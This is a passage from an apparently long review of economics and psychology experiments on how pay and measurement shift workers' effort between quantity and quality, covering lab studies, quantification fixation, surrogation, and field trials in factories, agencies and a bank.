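The sums involved two qualities of one product, whereas *Incentives and gender in a multi-task setting* (Murad, Stavropoulou and Cookson, 2019) used two separate jobs. The 210 participants at a British university had ten minutes to divide between positioning sliders on a screen and counting the zeros in tables of digits. Everyone earned 10 pence per table, and £3 for positioning at least 10 sliders. One group got nothing for extra sliders. In a second group, each extra slider sent 10 pence to a charity of the participant's choice. A third group had the same donations, and the three largest donors also stood up to receive a signed certificate. In the last group, the three people with the most sliders in each session won £5 each.

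Participants with no extra incentive positioned 18 sliders on average, compared with 35 in the charity group, 37 in the certificate group and 51 in the prize group. The number of tables fell as the number of sliders rose, almost inevitably, because both tasks shared the same ten minutes. People shifted effort even without a reward of money for themselves, giving up their own earnings to raise money for charity. Those who reported a more favourable attitude to donating shifted more of their effort. Adding a certificate to the donations made little difference, and the difference between 35 and 37 could easily be chance.

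The prize had a much larger effect on men than on women. Men competing for it positioned 62.6 sliders on average, compared with 30.7 for charity and 40 for charity with a certificate. Women responded about equally to all three incentives, averaging 38.8 sliders for the prize, 36.8 for charity and 34.7 for charity with a certificate. Men were also better at the slider task to begin with, but the gap between men and women in the prize group remained after Murad and colleagues adjusted for each person's earlier score. That gap is based on 26 men and 26 women, and results in the prize group varied enormously from person to person.

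Competing for the prizes may not have raised the men's earnings. They completed about 25 fewer tables than men with no extra incentive, which cost each man £2.50. Sessions had 10 to 15 people, so the three prizes were worth an average of £1 to £1.50 per person, although men presumably won more than their share. Women gave up about £1.16 each. A contest may therefore shift more effort than its cost to the employer would suggest, because all the contestants work for prizes that most of them won't win.

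The neglected task in this experiment was counted and paid for throughout, unlike the factory worker's checking. The experiment shows that people shift time from a task with a weaker reward to one with a stronger reward, but it didn't test what happens to work that nobody counts.

### When the manager merely sees the count

Many employees aren't paid by the piece, but their manager can see how many tickets they close or how many hours they are online. Dadon and Zultan (2023), in *Missing the forest for the trees*, tested whether this visibility alone changes how people work. In their experiment, 166 students at Ben-Gurion University played managers and workers. In each round, a worker had 60 seconds to add sets of three two-digit numbers, and every correct answer earned the manager money. The manager then saw a score and decided how large a bonus to pay.

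The score had a 50 percent chance of being the true number of correct answers. Otherwise it was a random number between 1 and a ceiling. In one condition the ceiling was the total number of answers the worker had submitted, right or wrong, so workers could raise their expected score by entering nonsense. In the other condition the ceiling was always 7. Managers paid more for higher scores, at least up to 7, so entering nonsense in the first condition could raise a worker's pay.

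When the total affected the score, workers submitted about 3 more answers per round than the usual 6 or so, and got about 0.35 fewer right out of roughly 4.6, a drop of about 8 percent. This gaming used up effort, but only a little, because it was quick. Skipping a problem typically took about two seconds, so three skips used up a tenth of the minute. Dadon and Zultan also estimated the difficulty of each problem. With the fixed ceiling, workers tended to skip the harder problems, which was also in the manager's interest. When the total counted, they skipped more often and difficulty seemed to matter less, though the evidence for this second change is mixed.

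Each worker experienced both conditions, in one of two orders. Workers who began with the total in their score got 0.56 more answers right per round after it was removed. Those who began without it got 0.13 fewer right per round after it was added, which is indistinguishable from no change. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, so the data don't establish that adding a bad metric is harmless and only removing one has an effect.

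Dadon and Zultan mention a related experiment by Oosterbeek and colleagues (2011), which rewarded an investment that produced nothing of value. Participants invested more in it and less in the productive alternative.

### Goals, creative work and pooled results

Pay may not be the only reason people narrow their efforts. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1990 study by Staw and Boettger in which students proofread a paragraph, supposedly for a brochure promoting their business college. It contained grammatical mistakes and blatant mistakes in content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given a specific goal of correcting either grammar or content. Staw and Boettger attribute this to people learning from a goal which behaviour is valued. If so, the students with a specific goal may have thought the rest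 was someone else's job, rather than knowingly neglecting something that mattered. A clearer instruction could fix that misunderstanding.

Ordóñez and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gilliland and Landis (1992) in which participants selecting stocks had goals for both the quantity and the quality of their work. When both goals were difficult, participants gave up quality to reach the quantity goal. Setting a goal for quality evidently doesn't always protect it when people can't meet every demand at once.

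Paying for quality is not always enough to improve it. Kachelmeier, Reichert and Williamson (2008) had participants invent rebus puzzles, in which pictures and letters stand for a phrase. Pay depended on the number of puzzles, their creativity as rated by a panel, or a score that combined the two. Participants paid for the combined score did worse on it than those paid for quantity alone. A correct sum is easy to recognise, and people can get more sums right by slowing down, but it is much less clear how someone can become more creative. Rubin and colleagues likewise suggest that quality may be hard to reward when it is hard to observe.

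Jenkins and colleagues (1998) pooled the results of 39 studies in a meta-analysis. They found that financial incentives had a correlation of 0.34 with the quantity of performance, after statistical corrections, but no reliable relation with its quality. A meta-analysis by Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), which drew on 183 studies, found a broadly similar pattern. Incentives predicted quantity better than intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) did, but predicted quality less well.

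These results do not show that rewarding quantity damages quality, though people sometimes cite them as proof that it does. Finding no relation between pay and quality is consistent with people producing more at the same standard. An average near zero could also result from gains in studies that paid for accuracy and losses in studies that paid for speed. Only a few of the studies that Jenkins and colleagues pooled measured quality.

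### What a short session leaves out

The students who added numbers worked for five minutes, and Dadon and Zultan's workers for one minute at a time. Nobody had time to get bored, learn the tricks a clerk picks up in a year, or see the results of careless work. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Conscientious students might have given in to the 10-cent incentive after a week, while some students may have raced only because the task was new.

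Dadon and Zultan cite earlier research in which people doing simple laboratory tasks worked about as well as they could regardless of pay. If participants are already working at full effort under a time limit, they can do more of one thing only by doing less of another. An employee with some slack in her day can respond to a piece rate by working harder, so these experiments probably exaggerate how much of the extra output comes at the expense of something else.

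The stakes were mostly small. Typical earnings for a session were around $25 in the American experiments, and no participant could lose a job or a promotion. A few students with the $3 bonus earned much more, up to nearly $120, but that was a reward for accuracy. Being conscientious also costs little when the stakes are small, and a student who gives up $3 to get his sums right might not give up a tenth of his salary.

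Finally, the experimenter decides which neglected part of the work has value, and participants may disagree. Nobody needed the sums in Wisconsin, so a student who submitted nonsense for 10 cents harmed no one, and was following the rules as written. A machinist who lets a cracked part through, by contrast, knows that somebody may have to use it. Staw and Boettger tried to give the work a purpose with their brochure. Participants may also suspect that the experimenter is watching the part of the work that earns nothing. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues studied such beliefs both in the laboratory and among hired workers, who had an actual employer.

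## Experiments in which measurement alone changes choices

In the multitask model, measurement changes how people divide their effort only if some reward depends on the measurement. A worker on a flat wage should divide her time the same way whether or not a counter on the wall displays her output. If she divides it differently because of the counter, the model is missing a cause of her behavior.

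Even a weak effect of this kind could matter. In the worked example with k at 0.5, suppose the counter makes the worker act as if she earned a piece rate of 0.1, although her pay hasn't changed. Her effort on output would rise from 1 to about 1.13, and her checking would fall from 1 to about 0.93. The owner would have to take down the counter to fix this, because there is no piece rate to lower.

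Researchers in psychology, accounting and marketing have looked for such effects, mostly by studying choices rather than work.

### The same facts in a different format

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with about 23,000 people. The researchers preregistered every experiment, putting their plans on record beforehand. In a typical experiment, people chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly assigned which respect each participant saw in numbers and which in words or pictures.

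In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between Hotel Milton, which cost $100 a night and had three stars, and Hotel Luxe, which cost $400 and had five. Half saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of star icons. The other half saw the ratings as 3.0 and 5.0 and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Participants knew that prices on the site ran from $100 to $500, so they could work out that each cash symbol stood for $100. Among those who saw numeric ratings, 51.6 percent chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0 percent of those who saw numeric prices. Chang and colleagues call this pattern quantification fixation.

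With icons, the shift could have occurred simply because the gap between $100 and $400 looks bigger than the gap between one cash symbol and four. But the shift also appeared in each of several experiments that used other formats. Participants choosing a summer intern saw one grade as a letter and the other as a percentage range. Those choosing a conference site had a key in which "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3. In the hiring and charity experiments, bar graphs filled in proportion to the score.

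| Choice | Participants | Option | Chosen when its strong side was numeric | Chosen when its weak side was numeric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | Better rated, dearer | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | Better at management, worse at calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | 1,000 | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Worker to hire | 1,000 | Better at a maths game, worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
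| Charity (in person) | 701 | Better on finance, worse on culture | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity (US national sample) | 602 | Better on finance, worse on culture | 56.0% | 25.9% |

In another experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay with the firm. When both likelihoods were given in numbers, 27.9 percent chose the first engineer, compared with 32.7 percent when both were in words, a difference that could be random. The figure was 44.2 percent when only the likelihood of advancement was in numbers, and 21.8 percent when only the likelihood of staying was. So the distortion came from putting a number on one quality and not the other. An employer might reduce it by putting even a rough number on the neglected quality, without attaching any pay to it.

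Most of these choices were hypothetical, but some had real stakes. In the hiring experiment, participants earned 5 cents for each trivia question their chosen worker had answered correctly. The maths score predicted trivia performance better than the angles score did, and people who saw the angles score in numbers earned 6 percent less, or about 26 cents instead of 28. The charity choices determined where real one-dollar donations went.

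Chang and colleagues also tested the charity choice on social media, using an advertisement that invited users to vote on which charity should receive $1,000. They wanted 1,000 voters and got 236. The charity with better finances won 48.3 percent of the votes when finance was presented as a number and 35.6 percent when culture was, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). They count this among the 20 of their 21 experiments that demonstrate the effect. Because one team ran all 21, the results are less independent of one another than results from 21 separate teams would be.

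A result in the paper's *Supplementary Materials* only partly supports the theory. In this experiment, 1,000 people each saw just one of the two hotels and said whether they would book it. For Hotel Luxe, 72.4 percent said yes when its rating was numeric, compared with 40.2 percent when its price was. Hotel Milton's selling point was its price, so a numeric price should have helped it. Instead, slightly fewer people said yes when its price was numeric (45.4 percent) than when its rating was (49.6 percent), though that gap could easily be chance. Perhaps seeing "$400" put people off, while "$100" did not seem like a bargain.

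### Why numbers get more weight

Chang and colleagues argue that people can compare numbers more easily than words or pictures, and that they give more weight to differences they find easy to judge. To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two proposed parks, one that would benefit the community more and one that was more efficient. Bar graphs showed one attribute and numerical scores showed the other. Some participants saw scores of 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same proportions written as 51/68 and 23/92, which are harder to compare.

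With round numbers, 84.1 percent chose the more beneficial park when benefit was shown as numbers, and 75.0 percent did when efficiency was. With awkward numbers, the figures were 72.7 and 78.4 percent. This looks more like a small reversal of the effect than the weakening Chang and colleagues describe, with people leaning toward whichever side appeared as a bar graph. That fits their explanation, because two bars are easier to compare than 51/68 and 23/92. It also suggests that digits aren't special, and that a clear chart of one task could draw attention away from another just as a count might.

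People who felt more comfortable with numbers were more susceptible. In the national sample, each additional point on a six-point scale of comfort widened the gap between the two formats by about 10 percentage points. Skill with numbers made no detectable difference, although the test had only four questions.

Most of the effect can't be explained by people taking a number as a hint that the measured attribute matters. Chang and colleagues asked 500 people whether cost or travel time was more important in choosing a restaurant. They found that 72.4 percent said cost when cost was given as a number, and 76.4 percent said cost when travel time was. These results rule out a difference of more than about 10 points, whereas the format had shifted actual choices between the same restaurants by about 26 points.

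However, this doesn't rule out that measurement acts as a hint in the workplace, because employees, unlike survey respondents, have a boss. An employee whose manager starts counting closed tickets may infer that the manager cares about them, and that inference may well be right.

Carelessness does not seem to be the cause either, since the effect persisted when participants had to wait ten seconds before answering. In another experiment, 77.6 percent of participants correctly judged that the numeric gap and the graphic gap were the same size, and drawing attention to those sizes did not reduce the effect, so telling people to look carefully may not help much.

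### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Quantification fixation concerns two different things that people value, such as price and comfort, whereas surrogation means treating a measure as if it were the thing it measures. For example, a manager who treats the score on a satisfaction survey as if it were customer satisfaction may choose a plan that raises the score but annoys customers.

Surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the goal, differs from effort substitution in what people believe they are doing, though the two can look the same from outside. A worker who skips checks to earn a piece rate knows what she is neglecting, while a manager who treats the measure as the goal thinks he is serving that goal. Removing the incentive pay should change the worker's behaviour but may not change the manager's.

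*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) explained surrogation by attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. A manager might ask whether a decision will raise the customer score instead of whether it will please customers. In two experiments, participants playing managers surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several. Having several measures presumably makes it more obvious that none of them is the goal. The tendency persisted when the incentive was gone, and even when favouring the measure meant giving up money, which self-interest can't explain.

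The same researchers then tested whether managers would surrogate less if they had a say in the strategy. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) reports that choosing the strategy reduced surrogation but, to the researchers' surprise, deliberating about it without choosing it did not.

Both experiments concern pay or involvement, so the most direct challenge to the economic model comes from *Surrogation*, by Paul Black, Thomas Meservy, William Tayler and Jeffrey Williams. They report that managers surrogated when a measure was present, even with no pay attached to it. They also found support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. This is a little hard to reconcile with the failure of deliberation in the earlier experiment. Perhaps thinking about a strategy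 beforehand doesn't help much if managers have to think again at every later decision, with the measure in front of them. The finding that a measure is enough to cause surrogation also doesn't show how large its effect is compared with that of a bonus.

Experiments that attach pay to the measure can be hard to interpret. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019), for example, 80 online workers played the manager of a city's water plant and chose among nine treatment plans. Cheaper plans produced poorer water, but the water was within the acceptable range under all nine. Half the workers received a fixed payment worth $5, and half received 20 percent of the savings, converted at the same rate. On a scale where higher numbers meant more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a difference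 of about one standard deviation.

Akinyele interprets this as surrogation. But participants with the bonus earned more by saving more, so even someone who understood that the water would be worse had a reason to make the same choice. The experiment also varied the city council's culture. Half the participants read that the council wanted to maximise savings regardless of warnings about quality, and the other half read that it took warnings into account. The averages were 6.03 and 5.58. The difference is not significant, but with 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

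Surrogation may also result from shifting effort rather than cause it. Jeremiah Bentley's 2019 experiment suggests that people first favour a measure because it pays, and then come to believe in it because they want their beliefs to match their actions. If he is right about the order, the habit of favouring the measure could persist after the employer withdraws the bonus. Bentley also found that having people explain their decisions reduced the distortion, according to Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* describes an experiment in which a flexible measurement system reduced surrogation and improved managers' decisions about investing in innovation.

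### Points and ice cream

People can also lose sight of their own goals. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) studied what happens when effort earns a token, such as points, whose only value is what it buys.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* summarises an experiment in which students could work for six minutes to get vanilla ice cream or seven minutes to get pistachio. If the short job instead earned 60 points, exchangeable for vanilla, and the long job earned 100 points, exchangeable for pistachio, the work and the ice cream would be the same. A student who prefers vanilla should therefore still take the short job, but the long job would now seem to offer 40 more points for one more minute.

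Hsee and colleagues found that introducing such a token can change which option people choose, and they identified three ways it can mislead. It can make an option look better than it is, as in the ice cream case. It can make an uncertain option look certain, for instance when work earns a guaranteed number of points but the points only buy a lottery ticket. It can also hide diminishing returns. If the tenth hour of work earns as many points as the first but adds less to the final prize, people who watch the points may work longer than the prize justifies.

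Participants earned something for their effort, so these experiments don't isolate measurement from reward. The results are still a problem for the economic model, because a student who prefers vanilla but works an extra minute for pistachio has done worse by her own standards, and no employer's goal is involved.

### Counting one's own leisure

*The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) reports six experiments with no employer or reward, in which people coloured, read or walked and some had their output counted. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, says that counting led people to do more but could make them enjoy the activity less, and that they did less of it once the counting stopped. Etkin argues that counting draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel more like work. Earlier research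 had found that outside rewards can undermine people's interest in an activity for its own sake, and in these experiments counting alone seems to have had the same effect.

Someone who walks for pleasure and starts counting her steps may take more steps but enjoy them less, even though she has not moved time from one task to another. Her enjoyment is the unmeasured good. Counting has changed her cost of effort, which the multitask model takes as given.

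The drop after counting stops could mislead a researcher. Suppose a firm displays its workers' output for a month and then takes the display down. Output the next month may be lower than it was before the display went up, so using that month as the baseline would exaggerate the display's effect.

Pettinico and Milne (2017), in *Living by the numbers*, are more favourable to counting. They found that self-quantification affected people's motivation in several areas of life, and they encourage firms to build it into products meant to change behaviour, though they caution that older consumers are harder to convince. This doesn't contradict Etkin, since someone trying to lose weight may welcome anything that makes her walk more, whether or not she enjoys the walk.

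### From a single choice to weeks of work

Choosing a hotel takes a minute and requires no effort afterwards, whereas people shift effort at work through many small decisions over weeks or months. Chang's participants also weren't being measured themselves. The numbers described their options, and in several scenarios they took the principal's role, deciding whom to promote or which project to fund. The results are better evidence about how managers judge than about how employees work, but they may still matter for employees. If managers give too much weight to quantified information when they decide on promotions, then counted work is rewarded in a way no contract mentions, and an employee who notices has an economic reason to shift her effort toward it.

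A shift of 18.6 points in the share of people choosing a hotel does not mean that anyone's effort shifted by 18.6 percent. If many participants were nearly indifferent between the hotels, a slight extra weight on ratings would have been enough to change their choice. But close decisions are also common at work. A machinist decides all day whether to check one more part or start the next, and a slight bias toward starting the next could add up to noticeable neglect of checking.

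Experience might correct the shift toward what is measured or make it worse. A survey respondent who picks a hotel never finds out what it was like, while a machinist may hear about the parts that were returned. But she sees her parts counter go up every few minutes, and a complaint about a bad part may take months to reach her, if it ever does.

Etkin's experiments come closer to measuring effort because they recorded how much people did. But they examined one activity at a time, so they can't show what people would have neglected in order to do more of it. The surrogation experiments involve a goal and an imperfect measure of it, as many jobs do, but participants made decisions in a scenario and didn't have to carry them out. These experiments make it plausible that a count can shift effort even when pay doesn't depend on it, and they give an employer some reason to doubt that dropping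 a bonus while keeping the dashboard would undo the damage. They don't estimate how much effort would shift.

Researchers could directly test whether measurement alone shifts effort by paying workers a flat wage, showing a randomly chosen half of them a running count of one task, and auditing both groups' other work for several weeks. Managers would have to receive the same information about both groups, and the workers would have to know that. Otherwise, workers who see the count might be trying to earn a promotion.

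## Randomised trials in workplaces

People who do the same job every day know how fast they can work and whether anyone is likely to notice if they cut corners. A trial that changes their pay and secretly records the work they might neglect can show how they use that knowledge.

### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial between 2009 and 2012 at five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian. The 126 workers did simple jobs, such as packing wall clocks or wedging parts into clock mechanisms. Managers counted each worker's output, even where they paid by the hour. But they inspected at most 5 percent of the products and kept no record of who made each one, so workers risked almost nothing by being careless.

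The researchers ran nine sessions, each typically lasting three days. On the first day they recorded normal output. On the second day, a randomly chosen half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. On the third day the groups swapped. In one session at a clock factory, where workers averaged 597 parts an hour, the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each part beyond 700. Bonuses added about 40 percent to base pay. Inspectors working for the researchers secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to the person who had made it. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

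In the 2013 working paper, Hong and colleagues compared work under the bonus with work on the first day. Output rose by 25.6 percent and the defect rate by 61.3 percent. But output also rose by about 9 percent when workers received a letter that only thanked them, so comparing the two letters gives a better estimate of the bonus's effect. In a 2015 draft, that comparison showed that the bonus raised output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent.

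The averages combine two groups of workers who responded very differently to the bonus. About half normally earned a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 50.1 percent and their defect rate by 97.2 percent compared with the first day, or by 29.0 and 97.0 percent compared with the thank-you letter. The other half already earned piece rates. Their output rose by only 4.9 percent compared with the first day, or 3.7 percent compared with the letter, and their defect rate did not change significantly. In the version published in 2018, Hong and colleagues also report a statistically significant trade-off only for workers on a flat wage.

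| | First day | Thank-you letter | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage: units per hour | 67.8 | 89.4 | 117.1 |
| Flat wage: defect rate | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Flat wage: hours in which workers met the target | 7.9% | 51.1% | 87.1% |
| Piece rate: units per hour | 568.1 | 575.5 | 594.7 |
| Piece rate: defect rate | 0.132% | 0.123% | 0.125% |
| Piece rate: hours in which workers met the target | 14.6% | 23.2% | 30.5% |

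These are plain averages over several products. The length of the first day varied between factories, so the first-day column is less comparable than the other two.

The figure of 97 percent probably exaggerates the damage. Hong and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the defect rate, but in about a quarter of all hours a worker made no defects. Zero has no logarithm, so they added 0.0000001 to every rate. This makes the change from no defects to 1 percent defects very large on the logarithmic scale. If only about 8 in every 100 hours changed in this way, the calculated rise would be 97 percent. Flat-wage workers' plain defect rate rose by about a third between the thank-you letter and the bonus, from 2.37 to 3.16 percent. Hong and colleagues report qualitatively the same results with the plain rate, so the direction of the effect seems fairly safe, but its size is less certain. Across all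 126 workers, the difference in plain defect rates between the two letters narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

Hong and colleagues note that output net of defects still rose with the bonus. Based on the averages in the table, a flat-wage worker who made 100 units an hour after the thank-you letter would make 131 with the bonus. If each unit could have only one defect, about 29 of the extra units would be good and 2 would be defective. The workers did shift effort from quality to quantity, but an owner might accept that unless a defective alarm costs many times what a good one earns. The owner would also have to weigh the extra output against the cost of the bonus.

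### Why the piece-rate workers changed so little

Hong and colleagues suggest that workers on piece rates were already producing close to the most they could, while those on a flat wage could have produced much more. The effects of the thank-you letter support this explanation. The letter raised the output of flat-wage workers by 21 percent, but that of piece-rate workers by only 1 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

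Flat-wage workers met the bonus target in 87 percent of their bonus hours, and piece-rate workers in 31 percent. In the hours when they missed it, piece-rate workers earned only their normal pay for each extra unit. Some of them presumably saw that they would never reach the target and ignored it. The prediction that Hong and colleagues tested assumes that the worker ends up above the target, so it often did not apply to the piece-rate workers. Their steady quality is therefore weak evidence of how they would have responded to a bonus they could reach.

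The two groups also did different work. Three of the four piece-rate sessions took place at one firm, where everyone wedged components into clock modules, while most of the flat-wage workers packed or finished products. The experiment did not randomise base pay. Piece-rate workers made roughly one defect per 800 chances, so there may have been little room for checking to get worse. The log estimate for this group is a 31 percent rise in defects from the first day, with a margin of error of almost 90 points either way, so the true increase could be as large as the one for flat-wage workers.

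Even if slack is the whole explanation, this result doesn't show that piece rates are harmless. Workers may have cut back on checking when they first went onto piece rates, long before the researchers arrived. An employer who adds a bonus to an existing piece rate and sees no further decline has learned only about the effect of adding the bonus.

### A letter with no money in it

The 9 percent rise after the thank-you letter resembles the Hawthorne effect, a response to being studied that is named after the factory where it was reported. Steven Levitt and John List re-examined the factory's data and found that they did not support the original claim, so the Chinese result is better evidence for the effect than the Hawthorne study.

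Practice doesn't seem to explain the rise in output. Workers who got the letter on the second day raised their output by 9.1 percent, and those who got it on the third day by 8.2 percent. If they had been getting better at the job, the later group should have gained more. The effect lasted through the day, at 8.6 percent in the first half of the round and 10.2 percent in the second. The trial can't show whether it would have lasted a week.

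The letter also helps to explain the defects. In the main analysis, output rose after the letter without a significant increase in the defect rate, so these workers could apparently go somewhat faster without becoming careless. The plain averages do show the defect rate rising a little from the first day. Still, the comparison suggests that flat-wage workers neglected quality because of what the bonus paid for, and that attention alone mainly increased their output.

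### Better work for twenty cents an envelope

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found nearly the opposite when they hired 66 temporary workers through an agency for a two-day job preparing a charity's fundraising letters. They paid 35 of the workers $9 an hour and the other 31 $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, which came to about $10.60 an hour.

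A worker had to match each letter with its address label, read it to see what else the recipient should get, and pack everything into the envelope. She then had to look up addresses in a long list, so that no household would get several letters. Supervisors collected the envelopes every hour but the paperwork only at the end of the day, which suggested that they would check it less closely. Later, checkers who did not know how anyone was paid went through all of it.

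Workers on the piece rate packed about 13 envelopes an hour and those on the flat wage about 14, a difference that could easily be chance. But the piece-rate workers made fewer mistakes, with 20 recording errors per 100 envelopes compared with 49 on the flat wage. They made 35 less serious packing errors per 100, such as leaving out a bookmark, compared with 47 on the flat wage, which is not a significant difference. They made 0.3 critical errors per 100, such as sending one household's letter to another, compared with 3.4 on the flat wage.

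One worker may account for most of the tenfold gap in critical errors. The spread among flat-wage workers is about what one would expect if one of them had made a critical error in nearly every envelope and the rest almost none. A rank-based test, which one extreme worker can't dominate, still shows fewer critical errors under the piece rate (p = 0.02). The recording errors are firmer evidence. They are also more surprising, because paperwork that took time, earned nothing extra and looked lightly supervised was the obvious thing to neglect.

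However, the piece rate did not make anyone faster. A worker who sped up by 10 percent would have earned only about 26 cents more an hour. Since output didn't rise, there is no sign that workers put more effort into quantity, and so no reason to expect that they put less into quality. The trial shows that workers can do better work under a piece rate, but not that they can respond strongly to one without neglecting anything.

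### A boss who can count can probably check

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues explain the better quality with a signalling model, in which a worker learns something about her boss from the pay offer. The model has two kinds of boss. One kind can easily count output and spot poor work, and the other finds both difficult. The worker doesn't know which kind has hired her.

In the model, a boss who finds it expensive to count output pays a flat wage. A worker who is offered a piece rate can therefore infer that her boss is able to count her output and can probably check its quality too. The piece rate gives her the usual reason to work faster, but it also makes her think that poor work will get her fined or dismissed. If that worry is strong enough, quantity and quality both rise. If she already knows how well her boss can check, she learns nothing from the offer, and the model predicts the ordinary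 trade-off of more output at lower quality.

The explanation depends on the ability to count output going together with the ability to check its quality. A boss who can count envelopes can presumably also open a few, but a machine that counts metal parts can't detect a hairline crack. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions could lead to different results.

Students at the University of California, San Diego, played managers and workers in a laboratory test of the idea. One manager in four could detect poor quality and could offer a piece rate at no extra cost. The others could not detect it and had to pay 40 points to offer a piece rate. Workers chose high or low quantity and high or low quality. Under a piece rate, a worker who chose high quantity earned the following points.

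| Worker's choice of quality | Manager can check | Manager can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 40 |
| High | 20 | 20 |

A worker who thinks there is a one in four chance that the manager can check expects 32.5 points from low quality and 20 from high quality. High quality gives her the higher expected score only if she thinks that chance is more than two in three.

In half of the sessions, a computer chose the pay scheme at random and the workers knew it, so they couldn't infer from a piece rate whether their manager could check quality. In the version where everyone kept the same role, workers chose high quality about 20 percent of the time under a piece rate and about half of the time under flat pay. In the other sessions, the managers chose the pay scheme. Those who could check quality offered a piece rate 72 percent of the time, and those who couldn't did so 1 percent of the time,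 so a piece rate was a sign that the manager could check. Workers in these sessions chose high quality about 80 percent of the time under a piece rate and 30 percent under flat pay.

This is strong evidence that people can make the inference. But the experimenters wrote the link between counting and checking into the rules, whereas the envelope packers would have had to guess it. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues accept that the envelope trial can't by itself establish the mechanism.

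A simpler explanation is gratitude for the higher pay, since piece-rate workers earned $1.60 an hour more than the others. To test this, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues advertised the same job at between $9 and $18 an hour and told 27 workers on arrival that they would get $18. The $18 workers packed 12 envelopes an hour, compared with 11 for 28 workers on $9, and made about as many packing errors. They made 33 recording errors per 100 envelopes instead of 52, a difference that is at best marginally significant.

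That drop is about half as large as the one under the piece rate, so gratitude could have contributed. But the raise was more than five times as large as the extra $1.60. If gratitude grows in proportion to money, it would explain only about a tenth of the improvement under the piece rate. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suspect that reputation mattered more than gratitude. They had told workers that only those who did well on the first day would be invited back for the second, and the agency was more likely to find more work for good performers. These workers had reasons to care about quality that the multitask model leaves out.

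The Chinese result is also consistent with the signalling model. Those factories counted everyone's output before the bonus was introduced, so workers learned nothing from the bonus about the managers' ability to check. Regular employees also had time to learn how light the inspections were, unlike temporary workers on a two-day job.

### Trees, lettuce and buses

Other studies of pay for quantity have produced mixed results, and some are weaker tests than they appear. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (Shearer, 2004) reports an experiment at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia, where workers were 20 percent more productive on piece rates than on fixed wages. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues list it among the studies in which quality was comparable under both. A weak incentive can't explain that result, because output rose considerably.

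Englmaier, Roider and Sunde (2014), in *The Role of Communication of Performance Schemes*, tested the effect of telling teams more about their piece rates without changing the rates. At a European firm, managers each led a team of more than 30 lettuce harvesters. The firm set a piece rate for each team every day and told the manager before the shift. For one month, a random group of teams also got a briefing on the rate and a note on the harvesting machine. Output in those teams rose by 3.3 to 3.8 percent and managers' pay by 4.0 to 4.4 percent. Managers had moved more of their workers to cutting, which accounts for roughly all of the increase in output.

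Quality in those teams fell by 2.4 to 5.4 percent, though the change was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that quality held up, because the estimated loss is about as large as the gain in output, and the firm measured quality less precisely than quantity. Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, cite the experiment as one in which quality suffered. The firm deducted money for poor lettuce and gave daily prizes for the best, so quality was measured too. A reminder about one reward may have distracted managers from another. That would make the result more like the counting experiments of the previous section than the case of the factory worker who skips her checks.

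The clearest trade-off comes from a non-randomised study of buses in Santiago, Chile. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared similar routes before 2007, when some drivers earned a fixed wage and others were paid per passenger. Per-passenger pay was associated with 13 percent shorter waits and 67 percent more accidents per kilometre. A driver right behind another bus finds few people left at the stops, so drivers competed to avoid this. Some bought information about the buses ahead from people who recorded arrival times at the stops. The shorter waits benefited passengers, but they came partly from more aggressive driving. The two pay systems may also have attracted different drivers or companies, so pay may not account for the whole difference in accidents.

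### Individual profit figures in a bank

The pay schemes in the cases so far rewarded a count of units or passengers. Manthei and Sliwka studied a German bank whose measure came closer to its goal. The bank paid each branch a bonus based on profit, and the branch manager divided it among the staff according to his own impression of their work. From July 2003, managers in 23 of more than 250 branches could see how much profit each employee had brought in, and the bank told them to use those figures. The bank had chosen the 23 branches at random within groups of similar branches.

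Employees in those branches arranged about 10 percent more appointments with customers on their own initiative, and profit rose by about 2 percent overall and by more than 5 percent in the larger branches. Manthei and Sliwka attribute the greater gain in larger branches to managers' limited attention. A manager with a large staff can't watch everyone closely and tends to watch the sales that matter most, which at this bank were loans. Employees then have less reason to work on anything else. Individual figures cover every product, so they should help most in large branches and with minor products.

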